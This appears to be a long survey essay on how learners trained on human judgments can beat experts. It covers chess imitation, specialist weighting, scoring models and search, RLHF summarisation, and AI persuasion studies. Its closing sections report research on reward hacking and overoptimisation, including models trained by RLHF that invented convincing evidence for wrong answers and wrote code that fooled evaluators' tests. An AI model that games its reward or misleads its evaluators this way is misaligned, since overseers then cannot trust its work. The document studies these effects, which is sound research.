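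Suppose that in some position each player finds the right move 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. A model that has learned this perfectly and plays at temperature 1 will also find the right move 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0 it will find it every time, because no single mistake is as common. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. They also prove that lowering the temperature is enough to beat a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes answers at random. The low-temperature model is the chess version of Goldberg's consistent model.

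The advantage came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated below 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That makes sense if weak players lose mainly by blundering at critical moments, and if different players blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated below 1500 didn't exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. As the rating limit rose, the moves in the data became less varied, which fits this explanation. However, they could measure variety only in common positions, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and they compared only three datasets. They also say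 their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* likewise interprets the model as a better way of getting information out of a group of players, rather than a new kind of intelligence.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* shows how much voting can improve accuracy when experts' mistakes are independent. It describes a language model trained on what simulated experts wrote about an invented world. With 100 experts who each got 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

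### Letting specialists answer

Voting works badly if most people are wrong about a subject. A learner can still do well if most of the people who answer questions about the subject understand it. Cunningham gives the example of an image model trained on scans labelled by radiologists. If a children's radiologist labelled the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labelled the animal scans, the model could outperform both of them overall by imitating each in their own specialty.

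For an invented example with numbers, suppose one doctor diagnoses 90% of children and 50% of adults correctly, and another does the opposite. On an even mix of patients, each gets 70% right. A learner that imitates the recorded answers, without voting, does as follows:

| Who wrote the records | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each doctor wrote 90% of the records in their own specialty | 86% |
| Each doctor wrote half the records in each specialty | 70% |
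| Each doctor wrote 90% of the records in the other's specialty | 54% |

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* gives a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r(x)$ be how well an expert does on question $x$, and $g(x)$ the probability that an answer to $x$ in the record came from that expert. To beat them both, the learner needs

$$E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0 .$$

For a learner to give better answers than the experts it was trained on, the experts who know more about a question must also tend to be the ones who answer it. In the simulations, a model trained on enough specialists reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts, as long as they wrote mostly about what they knew.

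People don't always speak only about what they know. Cunningham points out that those who talk most about conspiracy theories or pseudoscience may be the least accurate. He also gives the example of two people with different experience who answer every possible question, guessing when they don't know. A learner trained on their answers would probably end up with the average of their weights, and would then do worse than each person on the questions that person knew. Asking every expert to label every case may therefore make the learner less accurate, even if the dataset looks more thorough.

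### Answering a question that no expert can

Sometimes the records contain an answer that none of the experts knows. Cunningham gives an example in his weighted-sum model, which is easier to picture with antique chairs. Two dealers have both seen a chair with a maker's signature and its original upholstery sell for \$90. One has also seen a signed chair with new upholstery sell for \$60. The other has seen an unsigned chair with its original upholstery sell for \$50.

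The dealer who saw the reupholstered chair knows that new upholstery takes \$30 off the price, but doesn't know what a signature is worth. The other dealer knows that a missing signature takes off \$40, but not what upholstery is worth. So neither can price an unsigned chair with new upholstery. A learner with both records can price it at $90 - 30 - 40 = 20$ dollars.

*A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025) gives a formula for how much this helps. If every weight comes from the same bell curve, centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on a new question is $\sigma^2$ times the squared distance between that question and the nearest weighted sum of questions already seen. For the unsigned, reupholstered chair, that error is $3\sigma^2$ for somebody who has seen no chairs, $2\sigma^2$ for either dealer, and zero for the learner.

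The calculation assumes that the two effects can be added together. If buyers treat a chair with neither feature as junk, \$20 is too high, and neither record would show this. The dealers could also have worked out the price by talking to each other. The learner's advantage is that it has read both records, and with thousands of dealers there would be far too many records for any one dealer to read.

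Language models do worse at this kind of combination than one would expect from the algebra. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested a model on questions that required one fact from each of two specialists. For example, one person might know who wrote a book, and another where that author was born. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses from which names occur together. When the model could write out the intermediate step (the author's name), it answered more than 60% correctly.

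### Making better guesses from the same records

A learner can also beat experts by drawing better conclusions from the same data. Cunningham attributes this to better priors, meaning better assumptions about which kinds of pattern are likely. He imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer would, because people answer such questions that way. But it might use the cycle to make a better prediction if it is given the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" to complete.

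*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar argument about Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets. An AI that had to predict his next entry for Mars would do better if it worked out the laws behind the planet's motion, which Brahe never discovered. The page adds that language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Writing in 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

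Both arguments seem right, but they don't show that a learner can surpass the experts' judgments. Brahe wrote down where Mars was, so a learner trained on his journal learns from the planet's motion rather than from Brahe's judgments. If he had recorded only his predictions, a perfect imitator would have reproduced his mistakes.

### Mistakes that every expert makes

Averaging the experts' answers does not remove a mistake they all share. Suppose every dealer overvalues a certain style of chair by \$3, and each also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of \$4. One dealer's mean squared error is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. The average of 16 dealers has a mean squared error of $9 + 16/16 = 10$. Adding more dealers brings this closer to 9, and a million would bring it almost exactly there, but no number of dealers can bring it below 9.

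Choosing the most common answer can even make a learner's answers worse. If 60% of chess players fall for the same trap, a model that always plays their most common move will make the same mistake every time. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges share misconceptions about how much a piece of information matters, a model of their judgments will also weight it wrongly.

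Goldberg's results give an idea of how large the clinicians' shared mistakes were. He averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, then compared the weighted sum of scores that best predicted those averages with the one that best predicted the diagnoses. The two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.72. A simple formula based on known diagnoses, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, correlated with the diagnoses at 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the averaged clinicians. Using outcomes improved accuracy by slightly more than pooling the 29 clinicians had. Goldberg thought that whenever outcomes are available, a formula should make the predictions, and experts should look for new cues and better ways to combine them.

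A learner trained on outcomes isn't tied to the experts' beliefs, but the outcomes can mislead it. If a hospital's doctors treat patients with laboured breathing immediately and most of these patients recover, a learner trained on which patients died might conclude that laboured breathing is a good sign. A learner trained on the doctors' urgency scores wouldn't make this mistake, because the doctors know why those patients survived. Admissions data have a similar problem, since nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have done. The outcome can also be another human judgment, as when Dawes measured success by faculty ratings.

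For some questions, people's judgment determines the correct answer. Cunningham argues that a sentence means what the average person takes it to mean, so a learner can beat an individual reader by being more consistent, but it can't discover that everybody is wrong. The same applies to whether people like a slogan, but not to whether the slogan sells the product.

### Language models trained on outcomes

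Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, uses this difference to divide language models into two types. Knowledge-sharing models learn from human judgment and pass on what people already know. Knowledge-creating models train against the real world, for example by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, so they can go beyond what anybody knows. He accepts that models fall on a continuum between the two.

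He says that knowledge-sharing models are rarely superhuman. This is consistent with his 2023 argument that imitators can beat the people they imitate, because in his 2026 account a knowledge-sharing model matches the best person on each task. Such a model is better overall than any single person, but on a particular task the right specialist is still as good.

He cites two systems as evidence that models can now go further. AlphaEvolve uses language models to repeatedly change a computer program. According to its developers, it found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres and new algorithms that beat the best known ones on several problems in mathematics and computer science. TTT-Discover's developers report that it set new records on almost every problem they tried, and that its code for graphics chips ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. They say that experts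 or competition organisers reviewed the solutions. The Jacobian conjecture counterexample is a more recent case.

These results are hard to explain as averaging or as copying the right specialist, because the answers were new. But the answers to all of these problems are fairly easy to check, by running a program or doing a calculation. The results support Cunningham's claim for problems of that kind, but provide much less evidence about medicine or teaching, where outcomes are slow and ambiguous.

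They also don't show that training on outcomes made the difference, because a system can use outcomes after training as well. A model that learned only from human text could propose thousands of programs, and a computer could run them and keep the fastest. Cunningham mentions that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a best speedup of 190 times on a code optimisation task with the company's standard supporting software and 427 times with an experimental version. Both results came from the same model, so its training can't explain the difference.

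## Using the learner to choose the question with the best answer

A scoring model predicts how people would respond to an artefact, such as a slogan or an image, and a computer can use it to search for artefacts they would respond to better. With the copywriter's four attributes, the computer could simply score all sixteen combinations. Most slogans and images don't come with a short list of attributes, so the search needs a source of candidates as well as a way to score them. The full procedure has four steps:

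1. **Collect judgments.** Show people varied artefacts and record their ratings, or which of two they prefer.
2. **Fit the scoring model** to those judgments.
3. **Search** for artefacts with high predicted scores.
4. **Show the winners to fresh judges**, who supplied none of the training data. Mix in the best work an expert can produce unaided, and don't say which is which.

The last step is necessary because the search picked the winners for their high scores, so those scores can't also show that the search worked.

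When the records are comparisons, the scoring model has to turn choices into scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a standard formula for this. If $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ are the scores of two artefacts, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)}+e^{s(B)}} .$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when making comparisons than when giving numerical scores. Comparisons also help when a copywriter only sorts slogans into usable and unusable, because she can still say which of two usable slogans she prefers.

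### Ways of searching

| Method | How it works | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Score every candidate | The list is short enough to finish, such as a dictionary |
| Best of $n$ | Generate $n$ candidates and keep the highest scorer | A generator already makes decent drafts |
| Gradient ascent | Calculate which small changes raise the score, make them, and repeat | The artefact can change by tiny amounts, as an image can |
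| Reinforcement learning | Adjust the generator so that it produces high scorers more often | Somebody needs many outputs, or a long series of actions |
| Guided image generation | Steer an image generator towards a higher score while it makes the picture | The result has to look natural |

Enumeration soon becomes impossible. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ ten-word slogans, most of them gibberish.

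Best of $n$ avoids the gibberish by starting from a generator's drafts. Suppose the quality of those drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scores have a correlation of $r$ with quality. If this relationship holds across the whole range, the top-scoring draft will beat an average one by

$$r\,\sigma\,m_n ,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 20 drafts to 1,000 therefore costs fifty times as much and increases the gain by about 73%. A generator whose drafts are all alike has a small $\sigma$, so even an excellent scoring model can't improve on it much.

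Gradient ascent calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score, then changes the pixels to raise it. Changing pixels directly often produces specks that raise the score but make no difference to a viewer, so researchers usually adjust the inputs to an image generator instead. The method is harder to use on text because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog".

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes something, the scoring model scores it, and training makes the generator more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. This takes a lot of computation up front. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed the equivalent of one graphics chip running for 320 days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser this way. But the trained generator then needs only one attempt per summary, while best of $n$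 needs $n$.

Many image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. A model that recognises whether a picture fits a caption can steer those steps. Cunningham calls image synthesis an "inversion of tacit knowledge", and says that algorithms only roughly match people at recognising images but far outperform them at making new ones. But diffusion models also train on huge numbers of finished pictures, so their skill at making images doesn't come from recognition alone.

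### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train machines on tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Because a person can't easily show Hopper how to move its joints, the researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A scoring model learned from these choices while reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's movements to raise the predicted score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright.

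The scoring model learned only from recorded human judgments, as the argument requires. But the evidence for success is a video, and nobody compared the robot with a person's best attempt to program a backflip. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward a backflip. Two years later, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded backflip reward as a comparison, so such a formula may be easier to write than they thought.

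The judges also probably contributed little tacit knowledge. Most people can say that a backflip is a full backward turn in the air that ends on the feet. They can't say how to move the joints, but Hopper learned its movements by trial and error in the simulator. On another task, with a robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than automatic ones based on the task's true score. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their telling the judges to prefer an upright robot, which is explicit knowledge.

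### Learning what people write or what they prefer

Stiennon and colleagues studied summarization, a task that people can both do and judge. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post. The researchers first trained language models to imitate these summaries. They then hired people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a scoring model on the choices, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted scores. The public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

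Judges preferred the imitating model's summaries to the posters' own 43% of the time. A model a tenth of the size, with the extra training on comparisons, won 61% of the time. A larger version of that model won about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for its tendency to write longer summaries. The models beat the writers only when they also learned from people's preferences, which is what one would expect if people recognise good summaries more reliably than they write them.

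Cunningham objects that the comparison isn't quite fair. The judges were explicitly told to look for a summary that would faithfully convey the post to somebody who couldn't read it, but as far as he could tell, nobody had given the writers a reason to write one. Reddit users summarizing their own posts know that readers have the whole post in front of them. One poster summarized his request for dating advice by describing himself as "terrified", which may have helped him get replies.

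Stiennon and colleagues' work on news articles also supports the objection, because their judges preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. Beating a summary that somebody happened to write is therefore weak evidence of beating a skilled writer. A fairer test would pay good writers to meet the judges' criteria and give them time to revise. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford an equal amount of high-quality human writing for the imitating model to learn from, so part of its disadvantage may come from copying careless summaries.

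Cunningham also quotes a study by Lee and colleagues in which a language model gave the feedback instead of people. Summaries from the model trained on that feedback beat human-written ones 79% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on human feedback. A model can therefore win this often without human judgments collected for the task, although the language model giving the feedback had itself learned from human text.

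*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and scoring as ways to make language models more persuasive. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a language model and rated it again. The researchers trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one with the highest score.

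On two openly available models, choosing replies by score moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points. Imitation added 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. With the scoring model, the smaller language model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. On leading commercial models, the scoring model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because these models' replies were more alike, which means a smaller $\sigma$ in the formula above.

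These results are good evidence that searching against a scoring model works. The people in the training data didn't need to know what had persuaded them; they only had to report their opinions before and after the conversation. But the experiment included no human persuaders, so it can't show that the method beats experts. The extra persuasion also came with slightly less accurate claims.

### Pictures that people remember

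Memory provides a test whose right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People have some idea of which pictures they will remember, but it isn't clear how accurate it is. *What Makes a Photograph Memorable?* (Isola, Xiao and colleagues, 2014) found that people's opinions about which photographs were memorable didn't predict which ones others remembered. *Judgments of Learning Reveal Conscious Access to Stimulus Memorability* (Saito, Kolisnyk and Fukuda, 2023) found that people's judgments of how likely they were to remember each picture did partly track memorability.

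Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a scoring model to make pictures more memorable. The model, MemNet, had learned from records of which photographs people recognised in memory games, so its training data were people's memories and not their opinions about memory. An image generator turned a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The researchers then trained a direction $\theta$ so that the picture generated from

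$$z + \alpha\theta$$

would have a MemNet score about $\alpha$ higher than the original. They made five versions of each of 1,500 pictures, with $\alpha$ running from −0.2 to 0.2.

They tested the pictures on people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 0.6 seconds, and participants pressed a key when they saw a repeat, which came 34 to 139 pictures later. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. Each increase of 0.1 in $\alpha$ raised the log odds of recognising a picture by 0.19. (The paper gives the step as 0.01, but its coefficient of 1.92 per unit implies 0.1.) If people recognised the original 70% of the time, they would recognise the version at $\alpha = 0.2$ about 77% of the time. The altered pictures were no easier to identify as artificial, so participants probably weren't remembering them just because they looked strange.

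The main object was often larger in the pictures MemNet selected, so Goetschalckx and colleagues made another set that changed only the object's size. Going from the smallest object to the largest raised the log odds by about 0.18, compared with 0.77 across the MemNet versions. A designer who had worked out the rule "make it bigger" would have got about a quarter of the effect, though the size changes in the two sets were only roughly matched.

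Making pictures more attractive also helped, but less. Each 0.1 step in predicted beauty raised the log odds by 0.07, though the two models' steps aren't strictly comparable. For beauty, the study shows only that the search raised the scoring model's score, because nobody checked whether people found these pictures more beautiful.

The memory experiment is the cleanest evidence here that a search can change how people respond, because the researchers tested its results on people and also tested a simple rule. But they didn't ask any photographers or designers to make the pictures more memorable. *CogBlender* (2026) extends the approach to pictures generated from written descriptions and makes it possible to adjust their memorability and three dimensions of emotion.

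### Putting the model's knowledge into words

A scoring model can help people state a rule they couldn't state before. Goetschalckx and colleagues looked through their altered pictures and noticed that the more memorable versions were often brighter, simpler and more colourful, with a rounder and more central subject. When they measured these features, most predicted what people remembered, but none as well as $\alpha$, so no single feature explained the whole effect. *Memorability* (2021), a later review, says that other techniques had mostly found features related to a picture's meaning, while Goetschalckx and colleagues' technique found differences between pictures of the same kind of object.

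Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) took a similar approach in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, training an algorithm on judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot, the algorithm accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. They then generated faces that differed in the predicted risk of detention and asked people what had changed. According to Bocconi University, more than 30% of participants said that one face was better groomed. Another difference was how heavy the face looked. Both features were related to the judges' decisions even after controlling for demographics and features that psychologists already knew about.

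The training data were recorded expert decisions. The researchers used the search to exaggerate whatever feature the algorithm had learned, rather than to produce a winning face, so that people could recognise the feature and name it. An expert who learns of the feature this way can then vary it on purpose.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that people and experts didn't already know about these features, "even if tacitly". But if grooming influences judges, they are using it without being able to say so, which is tacit knowledge in the sense used here. The algorithm's accuracy doesn't prove that grooming influences them, because judges also see the defendant's record and hear from lawyers, and well-groomed defendants may differ in those respects. Giving judges identical case files with altered photographs would be a better test. Judges might also want to ignore grooming once they knew about it.

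### Beating experts by other means

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct contest between AI and expert persuaders, in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and in the first three experiments they rated a British political position before and after the conversation. AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points more than random online workers did, 5.6 more than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research, and stood to win up to £1,000.

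These results are impressive, but they don't support the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers gave commercial models a written instruction to provide information, and didn't train them on records of what persuades people. Companies do generally use human ratings to train such models, but the study can't show whether this affected the results. The instruction came from the 2025 experiments, where it was the most persuasive of eight written strategies and beat "Be as persuasive as you can" by 27%. Researchers found it by measuring outcomes, and anyone can read it.

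In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed how the AI had been instructed and what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

Speed seems to explain the rest of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The debaters knew the strategy but couldn't type fast enough to use it as the AI did. A model trained specifically to write short persuasive messages might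 still beat them at their speed.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI again had a written strategy to follow, which was to explain what a donation achieves. The researchers didn't slow the AI down, so its larger effect could be due to better wording, faster writing or both. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the effects on opinion had mostly faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

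### Can the learner state or invert its own rule?

Suppose someone trains a language model only on slogans and the copywriter's ratings of them. The model may predict her ratings well and still, like her, be unable to say that rhyme helps or to write the slogan she would rate highest.

Early results showed that a language model can learn a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. For real celebrities, GPT-4 could name the parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty was with facts they had learned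 during training.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained language models on pairs of numbers $x$ and $f(x)$ without giving them the rule for $f$. Some models could then define the function in words or code, and could also work backwards from an output to an input. They did both without writing out any reasoning first. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated rules.

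A newer experiment comes closer to the copywriter's case. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on choices between options such as flats, loans and holidays. The choices followed randomly generated weights, never shown to the models, on attributes such as natural light and quiet. When asked, the models could report with reasonable accuracy the weights they had learned, and further training on such reports made their reports more accurate. As in the study of people choosing homes to rent, however, the attributes already had names, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could describe a pattern in faces or prose that nobody has named.

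A language model can have a milder form of the expert's asymmetry. This matters if someone relies on its explanations or asks it to write the best slogan in one attempt. It matters much less for a search, which only needs the model to rate the slogan it is given, as it was trained to do. MemNet can't describe a memorable picture in words, yet Goetschalckx and colleagues used its scores to make pictures more memorable.

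Anyone with access to the learner can also easily check its explanations. If an explanation is that rhyme lowers the rating, a researcher can have the learner score a thousand pairs of slogans that differ as little as possible except in rhyme, then average the differences in score.

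## When the search exploits errors in the learner

A learner can be accurate about most slogans and still be badly wrong about the one it picks. A slogan can get the top score because it is good or because the learner overestimates it, and overestimation is often part of the reason.

The copywriter's tacit weights were $(3, 2, -2, 1)$ for naming the product, rhyming, using more than six words and addressing the reader as "you". Suppose a learner trained on her ratings estimates them as $(3.2, 1.8, -2.1, -0.3)$. It is close on three weights but has the wrong sign on "you". It picks a short, rhyming slogan that names the product and doesn't address the reader, and predicts a rating of 7.4, but she gives it a 6. The learner's errors average zero over all sixteen slogans, but it overestimates its own pick by 1.4. It also underestimates the best slogan, predicting 6.8 when she would rate it 8.

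The copywriter still gains from using this learner, because her stated rule led her to a slogan worth only 4. A less accurate learner could do worse than her rule. Suppose a second learner arrives at $(3.1, -0.4, -1.8, -0.3)$, with the wrong sign on both rhyme and "you".

| Source of the plan | Weights | Predicted rating of its pick | Her actual rating | Mean squared error over all sixteen slogans |
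|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated rule | (3, −1, −1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First learner | (3.2, 1.8, −2.1, −0.3) | 7.4 | 6 | 1.78 |
| Second learner | (3.1, −0.4, −1.8, −0.3) | 5.6 | 2 | 7.5 |

The second learner predicts her ratings better than her stated rule does. But it picks a slogan only half as good as the one her rule picks, because it has two signs wrong and her rule has only one wrong.

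### When more searching makes things worse

Overestimation doesn't always make a search harmful. Suppose each draft's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then about half of a draft's lead over the average is real, so a draft that scores 4 points above average is about 2 points better than average. The top-scoring draft is not as good as its score, but its true quality still tends to rise as the search considers more drafts.

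A larger search can lower the true quality of the chosen draft if the learner scores a few drafts far too high. In an invented example, one draft in every thousand contains an odd repeated phrase that gets an enormous score, although the draft is no better than average. A search over 10 drafts has a 1% chance of picking such a draft. With 1,000 drafts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, so the largest search would almost always end with an average draft. Checking the learner on 500 random drafts would probably not reveal the problem, because most samples of that size contain no such draft.

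*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which kinds of error cause this, assuming that quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on quality, a larger search never does worse on average. If very large errors are common enough, quality eventually falls back to that of a random draft as the search grows. If the errors are largest for the worst drafts, a search can do worse than picking at random.

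The usual accuracy tests miss this because they average over all drafts, whereas a search that picks the best of 64 drafts chooses one from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time.

### Learner error and judge error

In these examples, the copywriter's ratings were always right and only the learner was wrong. This is learner error, in which the scoring model scores an artefact higher than the experts would. Showing the copywriter the winning slogan reveals the error immediately.

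Judge error occurs when the experts themselves approve something bad. An expert forms her tacit judgment on ordinary cases, so she may rely on features that go with quality only in those cases. Suppose a senior doctor has come to trust letters full of exact figures, because the trainees who write them have usually checked the patient's notes. A search for the letter she would rate highest may produce one full of exact figures that nobody has checked. The scoring model would correctly predict that she would like it. Her colleagues would probably like it too if they learned from similar letters, so somebody has to compare the letter with the notes rather than ask them.

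Cunningham's model assumes both errors away, but a real search has to check for them.

### Measuring learner error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early measurement of how learner error grows during a search. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they replaced the human judge with a scoring model with 6 billion parameters. This model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and they trained smaller scoring models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

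The large model's score, which counts as the true score here, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. This is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far a search had gone by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much the chosen answers differ, as a group, from the ones the generator normally writes. For best of $n$, this distance is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

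It is 0 for a single draft, 2.05 for 20 drafts, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the distance, the true score relative to an average draft is approximately

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scoring model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain is 1.02 with 20 drafts, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. So in this example, somebody who stopped at 20 drafts would already have about four-fifths of the largest possible gain.

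Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger scoring models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score fell less. Scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall but covered much more distance for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

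They attribute the decline mostly to the search leaving the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a scoring model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get, and the search will then produce answers that are far too long.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate scoring model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that true quality has four possible patterns. It can rise and then fall, keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise.

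Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the result depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a judge with 70 billion parameters, then searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The largest true gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 80% as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes fifty times as many new comparisons. In their theory, the distance worth searching also grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

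Gui and colleagues looked for declines in existing sets of answers that could be checked for correctness. They found few, all in code generation, but these sets had only 32 answers per prompt, and a decline might appear only in a larger search. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, they gave a scoring model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. The proportion of correct picks peaked at 4 answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. When they hid the question but kept the usual layout, there was no clear decline, so the unfamiliar format seems to have mattered more than the missing information.

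The judge in Gao's and Aouad's experiments was a model. Its answers are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, and it may share some mistakes with the smaller models. The experiments show well how a learner's errors grow under search, but they can't detect the judge's own errors because they use the judge's score as the truth.

### When people approve the wrong answer

Gao and colleagues mention an example of judge error from earlier research, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something similar happens with language models. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

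Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. In both tasks, the models were trained to score well on a stand-in for human approval. Models trained on human judgments scored the answers. Programs were scored on whether they passed the two simplest tests, because the human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. The evaluators then judged answers and programs without knowing whether they came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

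| Task | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scoring model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general scoring model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed most of the full set of tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

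*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the question task. The training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the scoring models never saw the passage. So the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the scoring models could only reward arguments that sounded plausible.

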